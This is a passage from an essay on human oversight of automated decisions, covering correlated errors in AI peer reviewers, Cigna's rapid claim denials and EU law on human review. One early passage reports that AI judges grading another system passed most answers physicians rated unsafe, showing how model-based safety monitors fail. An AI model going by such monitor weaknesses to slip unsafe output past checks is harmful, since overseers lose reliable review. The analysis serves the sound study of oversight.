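Part of that gap may come from the instructions, which limited each AI to five criticisms. Human reviews contained nearly nine on average, and short lists of a paper's main problems are more likely to overlap. The overlap also includes correct criticisms, so it measures how little a second AI reviewer adds rather than how often both are wrong.

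There is also some evidence that AI reviewers share mistakes. Kim and colleagues identified 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews but not in the human ones. Three of them caused most of the incorrect criticisms: lack of knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material in long papers, and exaggerating minor problems. A second model with the same weakness is unlikely to correct the first model's mistakes.

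The first AI reviewer on a panel is more useful than the second. A single AI raised 27.1% of the points a given human reviewer made, about the same share as another human did (25.8%). Roughly a quarter of the AI's criticisms were ones no human raised. A journal with three human reviewers might therefore gain a lot by adding one AI reviewer, but much less by replacing all three humans with AI.

Shared errors are more dangerous when models check the safety of other models. Abou Mrad and colleagues discuss *AI judges*, which grade the output of another AI system against written criteria. In one evaluation of software that gives advice on treating children, judges that had to pass or fail each answer passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated as unsafe. The judges agreed with each other more than with the physicians, and panels of several models matched the physicians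 no better than the best single judge.

A majority vote would not fix this even if the judges' errors were independent. If each of three judges passes 90% of unsafe answers, a majority of them will pass 97%, because by Condorcet's result, majority voting increases the error rate when voters are usually wrong. Failing every answer that any one judge rejects would catch 27% of the unsafe ones, or fewer if the judges tended to make the same errors, and would also cause more false alarms.

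### Two separate groups and a final reviewer

Layered review can remove most errors when the layers are reasonably independent. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes a system for transcribing French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two AI models from different companies transcribe each page. The system accepts the answers they agree on, and a person looks at the page to decide the rest. A second group, with two other models and another person, does the same work separately. A final reviewer then settles any differences between the two groups.

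Yi tested the system on one page with about 380 entries, such as names and addresses. The table shows the share of words that were wrong at each stage.

| Stage | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| The four models, individually | 0.044 to 0.141 |
| First group, after its human reviewer | 0.030 |
| Second group, after its human reviewer | 0.008 |
| After the final reviewer | 0.003 |

The second group was useful partly because it caught human mistakes. Comparing the groups revealed that the first group's reviewer had accidentally left one doctor's details blank. The final reviewer had to correct only 16 entries.

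Both surviving errors came from print that was hard to read. In one case, a line-break hyphen in the name "Taibout" looked like a faded letter. Both models in the first group read "Taitbout", so no person checked it. The models in the second group disagreed, but their human reviewer also chose "Taitbout". The two groups' answers then matched, so the name never reached the final reviewer. In the other case, the final reviewer saw the entry but overlooked a faint accent that the models had also missed.

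Yi's formula for the final error rate multiplies the error rates of all four models. With the rates measured on this page, it predicts at most one error in about 27,000 entries, but the page had two in 380. The formula assumes that the models err independently and that people settle every disagreement correctly. The two surviving errors violated both assumptions.

The test was also small, and the second group's reviewer was also the final reviewer. Yi argues that a separate final reviewer would have done better, which is plausible but untested. Yi later used the system on 13,595 entries and checked 60 of those that the models had agreed on. He found no errors, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%.

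Comparing two readers' answers to find errors works better for transcription than for yes-or-no decisions. Two readers who both get a name wrong will often get it wrong in different ways, and their disagreement alerts a reviewer. If two radiologists are both wrong about whether to recall a woman, they have given the same answer, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error.

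## What accountability does to the arbiter's judgement

A reviewer who would otherwise copy an earlier decision may examine a case more closely if she has to defend the result. Much of the appeal of a final arbiter is that someone who signs the decision and can face consequences for it seems likely to take more care than one voter among several.

But she may only become more cautious. Suppose a judge sorts 1,000 defendants into three groups by how risky they seem. If released, 90 of the 200 in the high-risk group would offend, as would 60 of the 300 in the middle group and 50 of the 500 in the low-risk group. At first she detains only the high-risk group. Then a newspaper blames her for a crime by someone she released, and she starts detaining the middle group too. The last column of the table shows a judge who is better at telling which defendants would offend. Her groups are the same sizes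 as the first judge's, but they contain 120, 50 and 30 people who would offend.

| | Original judge | Same judge, after the newspaper story | Judge who tells defendants apart better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants detained | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Detained, would have offended | 90 | 150 | 120 |
| Detained, would not have offended | 110 | 350 | 80 |
| Released, and offended | 110 | 50 | 80 |
| Offending rate among those released | 13.8% | 10% | 10% |
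| Discrimination | 70% | 70% | 80% |

*Discrimination* here is a statistical measure. It is the chance that the judge put a randomly chosen defendant who would offend in a riskier group than a randomly chosen defendant who wouldn't, with a tie counting as half.

The newspaper story changed the judge's threshold for detention but not her ability to tell which defendants would offend if released. A court that tracked only offending by released defendants couldn't distinguish her from the better judge, because the rate is 10% for both. It would miss the 240 extra people she detained needlessly, since nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done.

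The cost test for overrides explains why she changed. If a needless detention has a weight of 3 and an offence has a weight of 7, her threshold for detention is 3/10, or 30%, so she releases the middle group, whose risk is 20%. Now suppose she also fears personal blame when someone she releases offends, and this fear adds 8 to the weight of an offence. Her threshold drops to 3/18, or about 17%, so she detains the middle group even though her estimate of their risk is the same.

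A stricter threshold can be justified. Detaining the middle group prevents 60 people from offending and needlessly detains 240, which is worthwhile if an offence is more than four times as bad as a needless detention. But the judge's fear of blame gives her no information about whether an offence is that much worse.

### When having to explain a decision improves it

Psychologists have studied what makes people who must justify themselves think better, rather than just differently. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research. They concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience

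- whose views they don't know,
- that cares about accuracy,
- that is reasonably well informed,
- that asks how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out, and
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

Few real arrangements meet all of these conditions. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Hall (2015) notes that accountability can strengthen or weaken cognitive biases.

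The timing of accountability matters because people defend what they have already said. Tetlock found that people who knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves to an audience whose opinions they didn't know often looked for flaws in their own reasoning first. An arbiter who has read the case as a second reader, as sometimes happened in the Danish screening programme, may instead put that effort into defending her earlier opinion.

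The audience's views matter because the easiest way to satisfy someone is to give them the answer they want. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. A grants official who knows which fields her director favours is in a similar position.

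Judging reviewers by their process rather than their results protects them from blame for bad luck. Suppose a judge releases 100 defendants who each have a 10% chance of offending. About ten will offend, even though every release was correct under a rule that only defendants with a risk above 30% should be detained. If her superiors examine only those ten cases, she can avoid such cases only by detaining people she should release. A superior who asks how she estimated the risk can find real mistakes, including in cases that turned out well.

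Process accountability also has a weakness, because a reviewer can learn to produce good paperwork without making better decisions. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses these trade-offs for intelligence analysts and distinguishes changes in what people say from changes in how they think. An arbiter who writes longer reasons for the same decisions has only changed what she says. Her superiors can detect this from outcomes if they look at hundreds of her cases together, since luck mostly averages out over that many.

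### Answering for mistakes made with a machine

Automation bias can be strong even in people who know that the machine makes mistakes. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a flight simulation with 80 students. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right.

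The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet they had underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was 94%. They also got more events right overall than the students without the aid, which may be why relying on it felt safe.

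In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces such errors. It did when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants missed fewer events that the automation had failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

The result was less encouraging with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airline-type "glass-cockpit" aircraft fly simulated flights, and making some of them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way. Professionals may also feel responsible already, so a researcher's instruction adds little. Arbiters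 are closer to pilots than to students, so a formal duty to answer for decisions may change their behaviour less than the student experiment suggests. Wilkins adds that most accountability research has looked at people working with people, not with machines.

Even where accountability works as it did on the students, it can correct only errors that more effort would reveal. The checker who copied half of the earlier decisions let through 60% of the errors. She would still let through 40% if accountability halved her copying, and 20% if she stopped copying altogether. Students in the simulated cockpit could check every wrong instruction against a reliable instrument, but a bail judge has no instrument that shows what a defendant will do next month.

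### Judges before an election

An election makes a judge answerable to the public, but it does not meet most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The judge can guess that voters dislike crime by released defendants. Few voters know the details of a case, and those who hear about one usually hear about its outcome.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not make judges use the algorithm more effectively.

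The lack of improvement doesn't contradict the same researchers' earlier study, which found that most judges did worse than a risk tool at equal release rates. A judge who becomes more willing to accept recommendations to detain, and changes nothing else, releases fewer people, so that comparison no longer applies. The quick return to normal also suggests that the judges hadn't learned anything about risk, because they would have kept using what they learned.

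The misconduct figures are weaker evidence. Suppose a judge releases 830 of 1,000 defendants, and 132 of those released misbehave. If she detains 20 more people before an election, and 8 of them would have misbehaved, the rate among those released falls only from 15.9% to 15.3%. Researchers could easily miss a change that small. The election study is therefore good evidence that public scrutiny moves the threshold for detention, but it can't rule out a modest improvement in judges' ability to tell who would misbehave.

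### A recommendation that shares the blame

Blame can also move the threshold towards release. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already saw whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began recommending that judges set no money bail (a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail) for defendants at low or moderate risk. The formula behind the risk levels stayed the same.

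*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that before the law introduced recommendations, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail. After the law, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50%, although judges already had the risk information. This suggests that the recommendations did more than tell judges about risk.

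Some of that rise occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had been ignoring. To estimate how often judges had used the levels before the law, Albright compared their decisions on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap implied that they had used the levels in about 80% of cases.

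Albright then compared defendants on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points counted as moderate and one with 14 as high, so judges had treated them differently even before June 2011. After that date, only the defendant with 13 points got the new recommendation, so any widening of the gap should come from the law. She estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in these marginal cases, after allowing for judges who had previously ignored the levels.

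As a check, she examined people charged with misdemeanours (minor crimes) who had no risk factors. A judge can easily see without software that such a person is low-risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. A judge's mistake is visible only if she releases someone who then offends or misses court. McKay explains that once the law was in place, some of the blame for that mistake could go to the legislature. For the judge in the newspaper example, the extra penalty of 8 would shrink and the threshold would rise back towards 30%.

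Judges might also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature rather than to avoid blame. The results are consistent with both motives, and under either one, judges change their decisions without changing their estimates of risk. Albright also cites a study of US immigration detention. Release rates halved after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

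If fear of blame had made Kentucky's judges too strict, sharing the blame improved their decisions. It also moved responsibility for the threshold to legislators, who are better suited to hold it. How much jail is worth imposing to prevent one missed court date is a policy question, and legislators can answer to voters for it. A judge is better placed to answer for how carefully she assessed a particular defendant.

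### Blame that reaches nobody, or the wrong person

Blame can be spread so thinly across a panel that it has no effect. Suppose five members, each independently right 80% of the time, vote on a case. One member's vote changes the result only if the other four split evenly, which happens about 15% of the time. With thirteen members, an even split among the other twelve happens 1.6% of the time. After a unanimous mistake, every member can truthfully say that voting the other way would have made no difference. Under Condorcet's model, the thirteen-member panel is over 99% accurate, but only if its members work as hard as they would alone, even though they know all this.

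Layers of review can have the same effect, since each reviewer can point to another who also approved the decision, and the software company can point out that a human made it.

Loafing can occur outside panels, and panels can avoid it. In the monitoring experiments by Cymek and colleagues, individual feedback largely prevented it. A panel can make each member answerable, as a single arbiter is, by recording members' votes and reasons and later comparing them with outcomes.

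A single signatory can have the opposite problem of being blamed for a system she couldn't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The captain of the USS John McCain fits this description.

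Ben Green (2022) makes a related criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot do the checking that the policies require, so requiring a human makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable without fixing it. He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their proposed oversight works.

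The call workers in Allegheny County are an exception to Green's pessimism, but they had more information than the score. His argument is strongest where the reviewer sees little besides the machine's output. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) adds that human oversight can get worse with time. Spatola reports that in his own research, people who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more, and then had trouble noticing even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after long use of a system, which is a better test than asking whether they have permission to intervene.

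### Signing 50 denials at a time

The American health insurer Cigna has a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks the test or treatment on a claim against the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they don't match, the claim goes to a *medical director*, a doctor employed by Cigna, before the company refuses to pay.

Using internal documents, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that those doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes per claim. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said it took ten seconds to do 50.

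Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a simple process for speeding up payments, and that the process uses no artificial intelligence or algorithm. In a longer statement, Cigna said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, that the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks, and that PxDx denials are under 1% of all claims. It said that the check does not deny anyone care because it comes after treatment. According to Cigna, most patients pay nothing extra, since doctors in its network should not bill them, and a doctor can appeal or resubmit the claim with a corrected code. Cigna also said that its medical directors review the mismatched claims and have no incentive to deny them.

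Most of this is compatible with the reporting. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims checked, the software checked about five million claims in those two months and paid the other 94%. But that doesn't show how much attention the 6% received. According to the company's account in Becker's (*Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*), a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually, and no more than 50 are sent at a time. The former doctor mentioned batches of the same size. The dispute is over whether the doctors' handling of a batch counts as a review. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

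The speed of the denials doesn't establish that they were wrong. If the list is medically sound and the codes are complete, most mismatches may be claims that the plan doesn't cover. In that case the accuracy comes from the list, and a doctor's 1.2-second review adds almost nothing. The review is also too short for the doctor to find out whether the list is wrong about a patient.

Cigna wrongly refused to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor whose own physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A medical director signed the denial letter, although the test had confirmed the deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Few patients get that far. Cigna estimated in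 one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unappealed, though doctors may have resubmitted some of them.

A federal judge has considered whether such a signature is enough. Patients sued Cigna in 2023, partly because their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna read that promise as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", but the judge rejected that reading in March 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He was deciding only whether the case could proceed, not whether the patients were right. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) also removed three of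 the six plaintiffs from this part of the case, because they had no evidence against Cigna's statement that PxDx had not handled their claims.

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

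Cigna's doctors were accountable to the company, which sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly*, describe Debby Day, a former medical director who says her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy. She was catching mistakes in files that nurses had prepared. One file listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction avoided an almost certain denial. She says her bosses put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster.

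Day is only one employee, and Cigna says it gives its doctors no incentive to deny claims. But a speed target can favour denials without anyone intending it, if denying a claim is quicker than investigating it. The students in the automation experiment made fewer errors when they were held accountable for accuracy. Holding reviewers accountable for speed instead gives them a reason to check less carefully.

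### What accountability offers apart from accuracy

A person affected by a decision can want someone to answer for it even if that makes no difference to the error rate. She may, for example, want a reason. Van Terheyden's first letter said only that his test was "not medically necessary". The reason he got on appeal was bad but specific enough for him to see what was wrong with it and for an outsider to reject it. A real reason also helps people whose claims are rightly refused, because they can stop appealing or send the missing document.

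A person affected by an automated decision may also want redress. When an outside reviewer reverses one $350 denial, the patient gets his money, even though the insurer's accuracy barely changes. Redress requires someone who can change the result and has no stake in defending the first decision, so a named signatory who can't reopen the case doesn't provide it.

A panel can explain decisions and handle complaints as a final arbiter can, if it publishes its reasons and somebody has a duty to hear complaints. The person who explains a decision doesn't need the power to overrule everyone else. If a panel judges cases better than any one official, an organisation can let the panel decide and make its chair responsible for explaining the decisions.

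When complaints all go to one person, that person can notice that the same rule keeps failing, but can fix the cause only with the authority to change the rule or make someone else change it. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that this would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that the company had been paying, save about $2.4 million, and create "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. The people who approved that change had far more influence over who got paid than the medical directors whose names went on the denial letters.

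## What the law requires of the human reviewer

The patients who sued Cigna relied partly on the wording of their insurance plans. Some governments now require human review by law, and courts have begun to decide how much a reviewer must do to comply.

### Before the decision, or only on request

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

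An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, safeguards must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 therefore permits two arrangements. Either a human takes a real part in every decision, or the software decides and a human intervenes on request, as in the appeals-only arrangement.

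Other rules differ in when the human must become involved:

| Rule | Decisions covered | When a human must be involved |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, or on request if an exception applies |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Usually on request, with tighter limits if the decision uses sensitive data |
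| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal administrative decisions | Before the decision, at the two higher of four impact levels |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | Health insurers' denials on grounds of medical necessity | Before every denial |
| California's law of September 2026 | Firing a worker | Before the firing, which AI may not decide alone |

Although the British and EU rules look alike, the EU prohibits fully automated decisions with listed exceptions, while the UK now generally allows them with safeguards. More British decisions can therefore take effect without a human having seen them.

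Arizona and California require human review only before a decision that harms the person. As in any hierarchy, requiring an extra approval for denials does not prevent wrongful payments. Canada's directive requires human review according to the stakes of the case, so it depends on officials rating the impact correctly in advance.

The clearest way to break such a rule is to involve no human at all. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions about its drivers. It found a "complete absence of human intervention". Software blocked accounts temporarily over suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently over low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that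 the conduct ran from 2018 to 2022. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber is appealing and says people now take part in these decisions.

A collective claim in the Dutch courts, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, alleges that Uber's system also determines, without human intervention, which rides and income drivers can get. This allegation is not a court finding.

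### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 can still apply to a decision when there is a human at the end of the process. The CJEU's ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

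The court held that producing the score could itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks refuse consumers with low scores a loan in almost all cases. On a narrower reading, nobody would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

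A later tier is not the decision-maker merely because it comes last. If the score is the decision, SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions, and the safeguards, including human intervention, apply to both SCHUFA and whoever issues the refusal.

The ruling gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may have copied the score, or they may have examined all 100 files and agreed with 98 of the scores. The refusal rate is the same either way, so the bank would need other evidence that its staff made the decisions.

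The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight recommends that, as a precaution, organisations presume a system is acting autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to classify suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The paper offers no legal interpretation, but its presumption leads to much the same result as the SCHUFA ruling.

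### Authority that a reviewer can use

Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, summarises the guidelines that European data protection authorities use to interpret Article 22. Human involvement must be more than symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. The article does not generally require anyone to approve each output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

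These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and biometric identification. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main general rule on human review of automated decisions in the EU.

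Reviewers may have formal authority to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could change the classification, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The ability to override the algorithm would have met part of what Article 14 requires, but the bans would have conflicted with Article 26 because they left advisers without the authority it requires.

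Dutch courts had to decide whether human reviewers had real authority in another case about Uber, brought by several drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber said that its software raised a fraud signal, a specialised team investigated, and two employees had to agree before an account was closed. The district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the process, and that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven.

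In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers in the case. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that the company had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, quotes the court as finding the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating the account, which the court considered enough to make real human involvement plausible.

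The interview is better evidence than a signature that a person took part in the decision, because a driver can supply facts that the fraud software lacks. However, it does not show that the decision was correct.

Organisations may count overrides to show that their reviewers have authority. Hennis recommends that reviewers depart from the system's proposal often enough to show that they can. This makes sense as a legal precaution, but it could make decisions worse. Suppose a system gets 30 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and reviewers override 100 to demonstrate their independence. Even if they find all 30 errors, the other 70 overrides are mistakes, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 30 to 70. Reviewers can also show their authority by recording what they examined and why they agreed or disagreed, which doesn't require them to override anything.

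### Competence to judge the case and the machine

Arizona requires the reviewer to be a medical director. The AI Act requires overseers to know about both the subject and the system. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias.

It is easier to verify that reviewers are qualified than that they can correct the system. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. To correct such a system, reviewers usually need information that the system lacks, and a competence requirement doesn't give them that information.

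Training can still help the reviewer interpret the output. In the Basque Country, police and judges have used a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores and sometimes followed it uncritically. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of a system's failures, which is more demanding than telling them that automation bias exists, and cites research in which such exposure reduced the bias.

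Explanations from the system are a less reliable remedy, because an overseer may understand an explanation and still accept a wrong answer. The EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians, who chose antidepressants less accurately when the software gave incorrect recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations.

### Independence from the software and from the employer

Arizona's law requires the medical director to exercise independent medical judgement and not to rely solely on recommendations from any other source. A director who signs whatever the software proposes would break that rule. But the insurer employs the director and may gain from her denials, so it could still pressure her even if she judges cases independently of the software.

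The EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre as a reason to take that pressure seriously. The experiments involved 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

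The other example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 to find people who had supposedly been overpaid. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review. Management had set targets for the number of notices issued. Staff could already overrule the software, so a rule granting only that power would have changed little.

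The UK's Act addresses reliance on software. Anyone assessing whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. Without such detail, high agreement between people and software is hard to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool, but says it also raises doubts about whether the officers were judging for themselves.

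Having the reviewer record an opinion before she sees the output can encourage independence, and the EDPS suggests it for work that isn't urgent. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 requires this order. It would be hard to justify as a universal rule because it failed to protect doctors from a deteriorating AI in the heart-sound experiment.

### When one reviewer is not enough

Article 14(5) of the AI Act is the clearest legal requirement for more than one reviewer. It says that nobody may act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An example of such identification is comparing a face on a camera with a database to find out who someone is. The rule does not cover checks that a person is who she claims to be, such as unlocking a phone.

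This is a two-person hierarchy because either reviewer can block the identification by declining to confirm it. Suppose software reports 100 matches, of which 80 are correct, and each reviewer confirms 90% of the correct matches and 20% of the false ones. Suppose also that the reviewers' errors are independent.

| Who must confirm | Correct matches confirmed | False matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
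| One reviewer | 72 | 4 |
| Both reviewers | About 65 | About 1 |

The second reviewer prevents about three false identifications but also loses about seven correct ones. That may be a good trade-off if a false match could lead to an arrest. But if the second reviewer just copies the first, the results stay at 72 correct identifications and 4 false ones.

The word "separately" in Article 14(5) suggests independent checks, but the article doesn't say that the second reviewer must not know the first one's answer. The Act's preamble adds that one of the two can be the person operating the system, and that automatic logs of the two checks may be sufficient. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential version of this "four-eyes principle", in which the second person reviews the first one's decision, from a parallel version, in which both judge at the same time without seeing each other's answers. An organisation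 that wants the full benefit of a second reviewer should choose the parallel version, even if the Act doesn't require it.

The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. A second check can take too long when police are looking for someone in a moving crowd. But in these uses, a false match can also lead to someone losing their liberty or their right to enter a country. The exception removes only the requirement for a second person. Under Article 26, police using software to search recorded footage still may not take a decision that harms someone based solely on the software's output.

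Uber's case shows that the number of reviewers is weak evidence of human review. The company said two employees had to agree to each deactivation, but the appeal court still found the process solely automated for three drivers.

### Reasons for the person affected

When a decision falls under Article 22, the GDPR also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Metikoš explains that, in the cases against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, the Amsterdam appeal court required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. The companies could not withhold everything to protect trade secrets. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports a further ruling against Uber in October 2023,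 which led to penalty payments of €584,000.

The court also held that this right covers only fully automated decisions. A company that adds a meaningful human review therefore does not have to explain the algorithm under this provision, even if the algorithm largely determined the result. The court rejected the request for information from the driver whom Uber had interviewed, but granted those from the three drivers whose reviews were symbolic. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading and prefers that of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

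Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can ask for an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human made the decision using the system's output. This covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, but only decisions with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Canada's directive requires federal departments to explain how and why they reached a decision.

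An explanation of which factors the software used does not show why a reviewer accepted them. If a benefits officer confirms a refusal, the applicant may learn that her income counted for more than her savings, but not whether the officer noticed that the income figure was out of date. To contest the review as well as the score, she needs to know what the officer checked.

### No required catch rate

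None of the provisions described here sets a maximum error rate for the reviewer or a minimum share of errors she must catch. The GDPR's preamble calls for measures to correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of error, but gives no number. Article 15 of the AI Act requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and its supplier to declare that level, but it doesn't apply this requirement to the person overseeing the system.

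Suppose two medical directors in Arizona each receive 1,000 proposed denials, of which 133 are wrong, the share that the Medicare Advantage audit found. One director stops 120 of the wrongful denials and the other stops 5. Both have complied with the law if they reviewed every file individually and exercised independent medical judgement. A court might infer from the second director's record that she had not really reviewed the files, but only if it knew that many of the denials were wrong, because an equally low count would be normal at an insurer whose proposed denials were nearly all correct.

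Under the EDPS's definition, oversight is meaningful only if the human improves the quality of decisions. This definition would distinguish the two directors more sharply, but it is not a legal test.

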